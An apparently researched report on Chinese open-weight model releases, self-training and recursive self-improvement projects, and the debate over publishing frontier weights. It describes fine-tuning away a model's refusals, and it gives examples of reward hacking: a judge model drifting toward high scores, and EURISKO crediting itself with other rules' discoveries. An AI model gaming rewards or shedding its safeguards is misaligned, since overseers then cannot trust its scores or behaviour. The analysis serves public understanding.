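# Chinese open-weight AI models and whether self-trained frontier models should be published

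## Open weights and the Chinese releases of 2025 and 2026

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can't download them and instead send requests to computers that the developer or a licensed host controls. Since January 2025, several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have published open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by some months. Z.ai has said that its next generation, GLM-6.0, will be "fully self-trained", meaning that earlier GLM models will have produced most of its training data, practice tasks and infrastructure. The plan is relevant to an older dispute over whether developers should publish the weights of models near the frontier, the highest general capability of the time.

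### What a downloader holds

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in those layers, and the largest current models have trillions of them. The software that runs a model is short and mostly public, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

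Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, explains that users can reach a closed model only through a paid API, which lets one program send requests to another, while an open-weight model runs on the user's own machines. A hospital can therefore feed patient records to an open-weight model without any outside company seeing them. For the same reason, the developer cannot notice that someone is using the model to plan a break-in to a computer network, and has no user account to close.

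Anyone who downloads the model can also change it. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually serves ordinary purposes such as adapting it to legal documents or to a language with few speakers. But it can also weaken or remove the refusals that developers trained into the weights. Other safeguards of a closed service, such as filters on incoming requests, are separate from the model and do not come with the download.

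Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, then its most advanced public model, to comply with a US government directive that blocked foreign users. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). Foreign customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it, but nobody can take GLM-5.2 away from people who have a copy. Even Z.ai could not recall those copies if it later found a dangerous ability in the model.

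Open weights disclose less than open source, though companies and newspapers mix up the terms. Open-source software comes with its source code, so others can see how it works and rebuild it. Weights alone are more like a compiled program. They run, and a skilled person can alter them, but they do not reveal how the developer made them. For example, NVIDIA, which offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 to its own customers, lists the size, collection method and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with writing "open weight" throughout and never calling the licence open source. Z.ai, by contrast, speaks of plans to "open-source the model weights".

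### How a model gets its weights

Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the model starts with random weights and predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, while the training procedure adjusts the weights after each error. Z.ai's *GLM-5* was pre-trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to its model card. Post-training then turns the resulting model, which has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant, into a useful one. The model first imitates examples of good answers. It then learns by reinforcement, in which it attempts tasks, automatic checks score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. Programming tasks are set in training environments, which are simulated workplaces with files, tools and tests. Fine-tuning applies the same methods to a finished model, and once the weights are published, no one needs permission to do it.

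Post-training alone can improve a model to some extent. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more computing power used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work. Moonshot reports that the score on its own benchmark of long programming jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. K3.1 Pro also did better than K3 on Agent Arena, an outside ranking that uses real users' sessions to estimate how far a model performs above or below the average. It scored +5.1%, compared with +0.9% for K3, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for the Chinese technology site IT Home.

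Moonshot made that gain without repeating pre-training. K3's weights were already public, so an outside laboratory could have started from nearly the same place, though without Moonshot's environments or computing power. AI systems have begun to build such environments. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai used AI agents to create realistic environments and programming challenges to go in them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026).

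### The releases, from R1 to GLM-5.4

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the first of these models in January 2025. This was R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American reasoning model then on public sale, cost far less to use, and had a licence that allowed almost any use. Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Releases came faster in 2026. By June DeepSeek had released V4 Pro, which Shen counted among the recent Chinese models that had made significant gains, and by autumn it had released V4.1 Flash.

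Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, and it won over many American programmers. It was the first Chinese model to rank in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. Shen reported that Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, called it the "first open model that passes the bar as a daily driver". Earlier open models had scored well on tests but disappointed in daily use, so the praise was significant, although it came from only a handful of enthusiasts on social media.

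Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and put the weights on Hugging Face, the American site where most developers share models, on the 27th. It was then the largest open-weight model in the world. In mid-August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, made by further post-training GLM-5.2, at first only for subscribers to its programming service. It had released the weights by early September. Hugging Face's record for *GLM 5.3*, last modified on 4 September, shows 442,064 downloads and no requirement to request access. Nobody knows how many of those downloads were put to use, or who made them.

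Moonshot opened the paid service for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot met that deadline, though it was already 5 November in Beijing, and that it had removed material on hacking from the model's training before the release.

GLM-5.4 is the newest model in the line, and its weights are not public as of early December 2026. Z.ai opened it to Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November, and it can read images and handle a million tokens of text at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). The model uses a design called a loop transformer, which passes the text through the same group of layers several times to make the network deeper without adding weights. Z.ai's announcement, quoted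 in Willison's *GLM-5.4* (2026), says the company will publish the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening", but it gave no date. Z.ai also announced that its next model would be significantly larger and would appear soon, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). That model may or may not be GLM-6.0, which Z.ai has not released.

### What Moonshot published in November

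Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one example. Its Hugging Face page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the files to anyone, with a few lines of code for loading them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. That is under 4% of the total, because the model is a mixture of experts, a design that splits most of the network into many specialised blocks and sends each token through only a few of them.

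The design reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need different blocks and all of them therefore have to stay in memory. At the usual precision of two bytes per number, 2.8 trillion numbers take up about 5.6 terabytes. Compressed to half a byte each, they still take up 1.4 terabytes, and 问舟 concludes that a single computer with a consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running the model. According to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for K3, a model of the same size. The published K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 24 gigabytes per chip when spread evenly over 64 chips. Much of the remaining memory is used to hold long texts for many users at once.

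Anyone can download a model like K3.1 Pro, but most people can't run it themselves, because a cluster of that kind costs millions of dollars. Companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals can afford one or rent one by the hour. Everybody else uses an open model of this size through a host, which can monitor and refuse customers much as a closed developer does, if it chooses to. Such a release therefore gives full private control to fewer people than the word "open" suggests, though more people can run smaller models themselves.

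GLM-5.2 is released under the MIT licence, a short text from the 1980s that programmers use for all kinds of software. It lets people use, copy, change, distribute and sell the work, and its only condition is that they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it, as the software firm Lushbinary explains in a guide to the earlier GLM-5.1. A cloud company can therefore host an MIT-licensed model without paying the developer, however much it earns from doing so.

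Moonshot has moved away from that in steps. Kimi K2's licence was the MIT text plus a paragraph requiring very large products to display the model's name. For K3, the company wrote its own licence. K3.1 Pro has another, listed as "kimi-k3.1-pro", but the K3 licence shows what Moonshot wants. It grants nearly the same rights as the MIT licence, explicitly including fine-tuning, but adds conditions for large businesses. One applies to businesses that sell access to language models and let customers control the inputs or the training data. Such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. This includes revenue unrelated to K3, so every large cloud company already exceeds the threshold. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million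 dollars in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3".

These conditions don't apply to most users. A bank with fifty billion in revenue may run K3 for its own staff without signing a separate agreement, because internal use is exempt. A start-up may also build K3 into a contract-drafting tool without one, because the definition excludes finished products that use the model only within particular features. Companies that would compete with Moonshot's own service must sign the separate agreement.

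The conditions protect income but do little for safety. Apart from requiring users to obey applicable law, the K3 licence has no rule about what people may do with the model, and a person who fine-tunes away its refusals is exercising a right the licence explicitly grants. Moonshot could enforce even a stricter licence only against people it could identify and sue. Developers who speak of publishing "responsibly" therefore cannot rely on the licence for safety. Any protection has to come from the weights themselves or from the decision about when to release them.

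### Why Chinese firms publish, and when they do not

Limited access to chips partly explains why Chinese companies with shareholders give away models that were expensive to train. A developer needs chips both to train a model and to answer customers every day, and American export rules keep the most advanced ones out of Chinese companies' reach. According to Leung, demand for K3 surged within 48 hours of its launch and put Moonshot under strain. Once the weights were out, other companies could take some of the load by running K3 on their own chips. On the day of release, Willison found seven providers already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At least at first, the outside hosts added capacity without undercutting Moonshot. Publication also lets chipmakers adapt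 the model to their products. TechNode reported that Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its systems when the weights appeared.

Foreign customers are the second attraction. A European manufacturer may refuse to send its designs to a server in Beijing but still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines or on Amazon's. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, described the release as part of a wider effort by Chinese companies to win users put off by rising American prices; Z.ai's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. By October, Amazon's Bedrock service had added GLM-5.3 and agreed to share revenue according to use. 第一财经 pointed out that such platforms save a model company the expense of building a sales network overseas. An MIT licence would have let Amazon host the model without paying, but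 GLM-5.3 has its own licence, according to *zai-org/GLM-5.3*, its page on Hugging Face.

Investors like the publicity, as the headline of Chang's report shows. It is harder to tell how much of the jump in Z.ai's shares came from publishing the weights. The company had just launched a very good model at a low price, the day after its most prominent American competitor went offline for foreigners, and the shares might well have risen even if the weights had stayed private. The evidence that publishing helps recruitment is mostly what founders say. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that publishing gives a company cultural pull. An effect on recruitment is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

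Companies tend to keep their weights private when these motives are weak, since none of the motives is a commitment to openness itself. Through 2025, Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but offered the largest, the Max line, only through its own service. ByteDance did much the same with the models that run its Doubao assistant. Both companies already had large cloud businesses and many users, so they had less to gain from having others run their models or from the attention that publishing brings. Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro only as a service but published its successor under the MIT licence in April 2026, according to *MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi 1T MoE)* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out computing power.

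Z.ai itself has become more restrictive within half a year. It published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June and GLM-5.3 under its own terms at the end of the summer. In November it launched GLM-5.4 with closed weights, according to Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026). Three models are little evidence of a trend, and the company says it will release GLM-5.4's weights too. But it has not promised to release those of GLM-6.0, and if Amazon and others will pay for access, the commercial case for giving that model away is weaker than it was in June.

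## How far Chinese models take part in their own training

Z.ai described its plan for GLM-6.0 to investors before it had published a model or a research paper on the subject. The fullest account is in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, filed with the Hong Kong exchange on 31 August 2026. On 12 September, Z.ai announced a sale of new shares and convertible bonds, and in that announcement it defined "fully self-trained". According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, a Chinese press report on the sale, Z.ai means that the next generation of GLM will train in environments built by the previous one. The company calls this a closed loop of recursive self-improvement, in which models produce their own data, build their own environments and optimise their own infrastructure.

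### Self-training and recursive self-improvement

The definition is looser than the word "fully" suggests, because it lists the parts of training that earlier models contribute to but not how much of the work they must do. Z.ai also describes people taking part in the process. Engineers may still choose the goals, check samples and start each training run.

Recursive self-improvement is a stronger claim. It describes a loop in which each improved AI system is also better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better successor, which could then do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, points out that no single program has to rewrite itself for this to happen. The loop can consist of AI agents, researchers, automated tests and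 computers working together, as long as the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for further gains.

By that standard, Z.ai's system could become recursive while engineers are still involved. But AI doing a growing share of the training work would not show that the system had become recursive, because GLM-6.0 might be better than GLM-5.4 at everything customers pay for without being any better at building training environments.

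Z.ai expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion in September after costs. It allotted about 60% of that, some HK$23.5 billion (US$3 billion), to a budget item that covers self-training, the next base model (the product of pre-training), large-scale training and new computing capacity. Chips may well take most of the money, and 量子位 gives no separate figure for self-training. Z.ai expects to spend all the proceeds by the end of June 2028.

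Z.ai's plan also depends on an ability that GLM models did not yet have when the company announced it. At the results call on 31 August, co-founder Tang Jie named self-evolution as one direction for GLM-6.0. Tang said the biggest problem was getting the model to judge on its own when to stop and when to correct itself, according to *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑*, a report by 可杨 (2026) for the newspaper 每日经济新闻.

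### Data that models make and check

Z.ai wants models to generate training data because, it says, publicly available human data is nearly exhausted and the next base model needs trillions of tokens. In its pipeline, one model writes problems and solutions, and another reviews and tests them. Data that passes goes through four more filters. Fixed rules check that code compiles, that the reasoning is consistent and that the format is right. The code then runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Another model reviews the result, and finally people inspect a sample. The accepted data is used in pre-training, post-training and a stage between them that Z.ai calls mid-training, which teaches the model to handle longer texts and use tools.

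Running the code is the strongest of these checks, because the test results don't depend on a model's judgement. Legal arguments can't be tested this way, so their quality depends much more on the reviewing model and the human sample. A reviewing model's scoring can also drift. In an experiment called Meta-Rewarding, a model judged both its answers and its own judgements, and gradually came to favour high scores, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the field. In published experiments, repeatedly training models on their own text has improved some models and made others worse.

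Z.ai argues that its pipeline will improve as its models do, because a stronger model can set harder problems and check answers more strictly, which gives the next model better data. If that is right, this is one point where self-training could become recursive. But the interim results do not give the share of GLM's data that came from the pipeline, or how often human inspectors found errors in that data.

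### Environments that agents build

Every training environment needs a verifier, a program that decides whether the model completed the task. Z.ai wants thousands of environments, too many to write by hand, so its research agents collect patterns from real work. They turn jobs that would take a senior engineer several days into tasks with many dependent steps. Other agents attempt each task to confirm that it can be solved.

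The verifier needs care because reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, including cheating. 虎嗅网 describes an early case from 1981, in which Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO wrote and scored its own problem-solving rules. One rule got a nearly perfect score by adding its name to discoveries that other rules had made. Z.ai's agents write verifiers without seeing the reference answers, then look for such shortcuts in other agents' attempts and close them. A verifier is used only if it accepts a correct solution and rejects both an attempt that does nothing and one that leaves the task unsolved.

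Z.ai acknowledges that this process "still involves a considerable amount of human intervention", and making it more autonomous is the company's next step.

GLM-5.3 comes closest to testing the method. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai spent a month expanding its long-task environments and reinforcement learning. On the company's own test of realistic programming jobs, the rate of complete solutions rose by more than 50%. That is good evidence that more post-training improves performance, but it doesn't show how much the agents contributed. Z.ai increased the environments and the amount of training together, and the interim results don't compare environments built by agents with ones built by engineers.

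People also still decide the direction of training. Tang told analysts that in January Z.ai finished the base model for the GLM-5 series, which has about 745 billion parameters. The company decided then to use it for more than half a year and planned the training of GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 in advance. Z.ai has also promised that people will keep assessing its models' abilities and risks, and that it will invite outside institutions to evaluate them independently. According to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Tang has called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to artificial general intelligence while warning of new risks for human oversight.

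### The agent behind GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai's best-known result concerns inference, the running of a finished model. GLM-5.3-Flash is a smaller, cheaper model than GLM-5.3, and the first that Z.ai has served to very heavy traffic entirely from Chinese chips. Tang wrote in an essay on X on 17 September that an agent powered by GLM-5.3 had built the service from scratch in two weeks, on a cluster of 100,000 of those chips. The agent raised throughput, the amount of text the system processes in a given time, to 3.2 times the starting level, according to 雷峰网's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, a survey of Chinese self-improvement projects.

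In its interim results, filed with the exchange, Z.ai described a smaller role for the agent, saying it "assisted engineers" in writing and tuning the routines that do a model's arithmetic on the chips, finding bottlenecks and improving deployment. The engine also wasn't entirely new, since the team built it on SGLang, an existing open-source system. The filing is probably the better guide to who did what, because it carries legal responsibility and a post on X is partly publicity.

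The size of the gain is also uncertain. The filing calls it a tripling in one place and a 300% improvement, which would be a quadrupling, in another. Tang's figure of 3.2 fits the tripling. These figures all compare the final service with an initial version on the same hardware, and a first version on unfamiliar chips usually leaves a lot of room for improvement. A fairer baseline would be what the same engineers could have done in two weeks without the agent. Z.ai's closest figure is that the time needed to develop each routine fell by half.

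Faster inference can also help training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to generate a huge number of attempts, so a more efficient inference engine allows more practice on the same chips. Z.ai's training software already uses a shared data flow for training and for generating attempts. An agent that improves the inference engine can therefore affect how good the next model becomes, even if it never changes the weights.

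In October researchers at Tsinghua University and Z.ai, including Tang, applied the same approach to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and divides up its work. In their system, HarnessPro, one agent diagnoses weaknesses, another writes tests, and others plan and make code changes. None of them has access to the benchmark's answers. 雷峰网 reports that the cost per task fell by 53% while the pass rate on difficult programming tasks rose. This result is more informative than the inference one because the agents had to improve one measure without worsening the other.

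### Work at other Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Moonshot have mainly built places for agents to practise. DeepSeek's DSec, which it presented with Tsinghua in September, can create about three million sandboxes a day, ranging from light ones for a single function to complete virtual computers. The system runs on 30,000 processor cores with 250 terabytes of memory. 雷峰网 describes it as a cycle in which agents build environments that produce stronger agents, which then build better environments. The published numbers measure only how much practice DeepSeek can provide, not whether better agents build better environments.

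Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes while training and testing Kimi K3. Ordinary containers, a light way of isolating programs, kept crashing under the load, so the team switched to small virtual machines. Moonshot also put an agent in its training cluster to deal with runs that become unstable, which engineers previously had to get up at night to fix. When the agent detects a problem, it picks the best match from 26 recovery plans based on past incidents and returns the run to an earlier state. This work is useful, but it is closer to operations than to research.

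ModelBest, a Beijing company, has gone further with training software. On 24 September it announced ForgeTrain, a pre-training framework that AI wrote from scratch. The framework matched the baseline performance of NVIDIA's Megatron-LM after eight hours and passed it within two and a half days. According to an estimate in 雷峰网, the same job would take three to five top engineers at least six months. In October ModelBest followed with ForgeKernel, which writes low-level chip routines and came first in both Huawei's and NVIDIA's rankings for such code. These tasks suit AI because a computer can quickly measure speed and correctness, and a strong existing program provides the target. ModelBest's engineers now mostly write the standards and tests that the AI has to meet.

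Shanghai-based MiniMax used the term "self-evolution" when it announced its M2.7 model in March 2026. The company reported that M2.7 had changed its own harness over more than 100 rounds, testing each change and then keeping or undoing it, which improved its results on internal tests by 30%. The model's weights did not change during this process. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted at a state-backed technology forum the same month that self-evolution would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

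Frontis-MA1-35B, the most fully documented of these projects and one of the smallest, is an open model for AI research with 35 billion parameters, made by the company 衔远科技 and Tsinghua. Its developers describe it in 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026). The developers give an agent a dataset, a measure of success and limited computing time, and the agent has to build and train a machine-learning model. It can draft a new program, improve one that works, debug one that fails or combine two. The team collected 5,758 such tasks, mostly from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and scored each program against hidden answers.

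The team kept 9,014 individual steps from longer searches as training examples, because the final programs alone would not have shown the model how to reach a good answer. It favoured changes that later, successful programs had inherited, and added 17,245 complete first drafts. After fine-tuning the model on these examples and training it further with reinforcement learning, the team returned it to the search to generate new programs.

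On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past Kaggle competitions, Frontis-MA1 earned a medal 60.61% of the time with the standard search software and 71.21% with an enhanced version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the far larger Kimi K3 both scored 72.73%, just one medal more than Frontis-MA1's better result if the percentages come from 66 runs each, as they appear to. Much of Frontis-MA1's success came from the search software. In a matched comparison using the same model, the software used 41.7% fewer tokens than an older search method and found new best results at nearly twice the rate per token.

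Lessons from the search changed the model that proposes improvements, which did not happen with Z.ai's inference agent. But people still chose the tasks, the evaluator and when to train, and the developers say that full recursive self-improvement would take many generations of the loop.

### Five levels of control

Thirty-five researchers from institutions including Tsinghua, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Lab proposed a scale for such systems in a September 2026 paper, "The Last AI Built by Humans". The Rundown AI summarises it in *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3, it also chooses what the model should learn next, and at Level 4, it controls how the model keeps changing once people are using it. At Level 5, it can rework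 its own method of improvement.

The researchers sorted 491 papers by level. They placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. The scale measures control rather than power, so the Level 5 figure is not alarming in itself. A small laboratory program that rewrites its own learning method can reach Level 5 even if it achieves little. A company whose agents write most of its training code may still be at Level 2. Even at Level 5, people could set the goals, protect the tests and veto a release.

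The Chinese systems are mostly at the bottom of the scale. Moonshot's recovery agent fits Level 1 because it chooses among existing plans. ForgeTrain and Z.ai's inference agent fall between Levels 1 and 2 because people set the target and the AI worked out much of how to reach it. HarnessPro and M2.7's work on its harness fit Level 2. DSec is hard to place because it is equipment that a system at any level could use.

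Z.ai's environment pipeline comes closest to Level 3 because its agent chooses which kinds of work to turn into training tasks, which influences what the next model learns. Engineers still intervene throughout and decide what goes into a training run, so the pipeline seems to be at Level 2 with some features of Level 3. 雷峰网 similarly concludes that no Chinese company has yet let AI directly rewrite a base model's weights, and that none is near Level 5.

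Researchers have tried direct rewriting on a smaller scale. *递归自我改进* (王零壹, 2026), a survey of the field up to 21 November, describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights. The model improved over eight consecutive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. Smaller models either did not improve or got worse under the same treatment.

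### Help, net gains and recursion

Announcements about self-improvement often combine three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a model helps with training. Plenty of public evidence supports this, including code and data that outsiders can inspect. There are also independent tests, such as PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI agent can post-train other language models. *AutoTrainess*, which introduced an improved harness for this work, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 12.13 with a plain command-line harness and 19.58 with the improved one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 23.21 and 26.94 under the same two conditions. So the Chinese model can do some of this work, though less well than GPT-5.4, and a better harness improves its results considerably.

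A stronger claim is that a loop produces net gains, meaning lasting improvements that hold up on new tasks and are worth their cost. There is evidence for this within narrow limits, including HarnessPro in China. Outside China, AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its own agent software, with gains on tasks it had not seen. The evidence is weakest on cost. In research on what 王零壹 calls the "RSI tax", checking the changes accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the expense, and a simple alternative saved about two-thirds of the tokens. Z.ai hasn't published the cost of its agents' work, so outsiders can't tell whether its own loop produces net gains.

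The strongest claim is that the process is recursive, meaning that each round makes the next round better. No Chinese developer has published good evidence of this, despite signs of faster research at American laboratories. Net gains can continue for a long time without recursion. Tang himself argues that a loop is driven less by intelligence than by closure, which requires something to improve, a reliable judge and steady feedback. A system with all three can keep making its code faster without getting better at finding improvements. 虎嗅网 makes this point about AIDE², whose later versions did better on tasks but have not been shown to be better at improving another version.

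A newer model that does better at AI research would not settle the question either, since its developers may have trained it on more data or more chips. A more direct test would have GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each build the same number of environments, with equal computing power and equal help from engineers. Z.ai would then train two copies of one base model, one in each set, and compare them on tasks that neither set contained. If the copy trained in GLM-5.3's environments did clearly better, and the pattern continued with GLM-5.4, the company would have evidence of recursion. The weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are public, so a well-equipped outside laboratory could run the first comparison.

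## The case for publishing

In July 2026 Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, wrote in an internal memo seen by Bloomberg that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not be controlled by a select few. Tang argued that real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, pointed out that the timing was awkward, because Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were weighing limits on foreign access to the country's best open models.

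American companies made much the same case twelve days later in an open letter against restricting open weights. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter on 24 July. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

There are four arguments for publishing. Wide access stops a few firms or states from controlling the technology. It also makes smaller states and poorer users less dependent on foreign providers, and it gives tools to people who defend computer networks. Finally, outsiders can inspect and repair a model they can download.

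### The advocates and their interests

Huang is open about Nvidia's interest. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said in an interview three days before the letter (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Every company that runs an open model needs hardware, which Nvidia sells. According to Tom's Hardware, the model developers among the first 25 signatories, such as Meta and Mistral, had all published weights already.

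OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that each of them would gain if Washington blocked Chinese open models. OpenAI and Google joined within days anyway. Forlini (2026) suspects in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI was really worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer.

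Z.ai, Tang's company, earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from selling access through its platform and API, according to 可杨's report on the results call. Free weights attract developers, some of whom then pay for the hosted version.

Two other advocates have less to gain commercially. Stella Biderman leads EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that signed the letter and whose work depends on open models. Elizabeth Seger works on AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, though one of its main donors, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which rents out computing power. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi finds the cynicism of some corporate signatories hard to bear but still thinks there are important arguments for openness, including a wider variety of models and less concentrated power.

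### Control by a few

The clearest argument for open models, according to Seger, is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good (*MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026, a press summary of the magazine's article). Konwinski (2026) makes the argument at more length in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, a data company that signed the letter, grants that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons and that centralising access can seem reasonable. But Konwinski argues that centralisation would let a few private companies decide who gets to work on the most advanced models, which research is permissible, and how much of the technology the rest of society can see.

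This argument requires publication to transfer some control to others, and the adoption figures suggest that it does. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, it had counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. About 70% of the new fine-tuned and adapted versions in February started from a Chinese model. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the leading open models' tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% over fourteen months.

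Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated systems may fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a cloud company may download a large one once and serve it to thousands of customers. Most of the downloads also went to models well below the frontier, and about three-quarters of all downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, leaving roughly 200 million for Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and everyone else. The OpenRouter figures are better evidence about large models, since DeepSeek and Xiaomi led there in January 2026.

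Publication should also hold prices down, because rival hosts can offer the same model. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a programming platform that builds on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Chinese models are cheap, but it's hard to say how much of that comes from publication. Z.ai reports that its own cost per token fell by 80% between the start of the year and August, as it moved to large-scale inference on Chinese chips. It could have passed on that saving even if its weights had been closed. On the day Moonshot published K3, most outside hosts matched its price. Published weights probably matter more for later prices, because a developer that raises its prices can lose customers to another host. K3's licence weakens this check, since large hosts need Moonshot's agreement.

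Critics of the power argument reply that weights are only part of what makes an AI company powerful. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), a model, unlike ordinary software, is of little use without computing power, post-training, deployment and oversight, which only a few actors can currently provide. The paper therefore calls for public infrastructure alongside open models. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) goes further and sees the industry's "open" and "safe" camps as heading for the same future.

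*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a defence of open models by an employee of a company that serves them, argues that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to use such models for recursive self-improvement. The leading companies' internal models are also far ahead. Both points also add to the doubts about the power argument. If open models are too weak, and their users have too few chips, for dangerous self-improvement, then the models are also a poor counterweight to companies with better models and more chips. So far, publication has spread the ability to serve and adapt a model much more than the ability to make the next one.

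### Independence from foreign providers

The American directive that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 also covered Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic complied but argued that the government's security concerns did not justify the restrictions, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Foreign customers therefore cannot count on access even when the supplier wants to keep serving them. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, predicts that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't commit to a technology that officials in another country can turn off.

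China may be no more reliable. Jaipragas (2026), in *Open or closed AI*, a column in Singapore's *Straits Times*, observes that both superpowers have recently signalled they would shut foreigners out of frontier models. Jaipragas advises smaller states not to pick a side early. A downloaded copy helps them follow that advice because it keeps working if either government cuts off access.

Ukraine acted on this reasoning when it chose Gemma, Google's open-weight family, as the basis for its national language model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, wrote in the foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The institute concludes that middle powers can compete without building their own frontier models.

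The same argument applies to individuals. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that only open models allow activists to fight authoritarianism. When a dissident uses a hosted model, the company has a record that a government may be able to demand, which the dissident can avoid by running a model on their own laptop. A local model also keeps working if the internet connection fails, an advantage Brookings stresses too.

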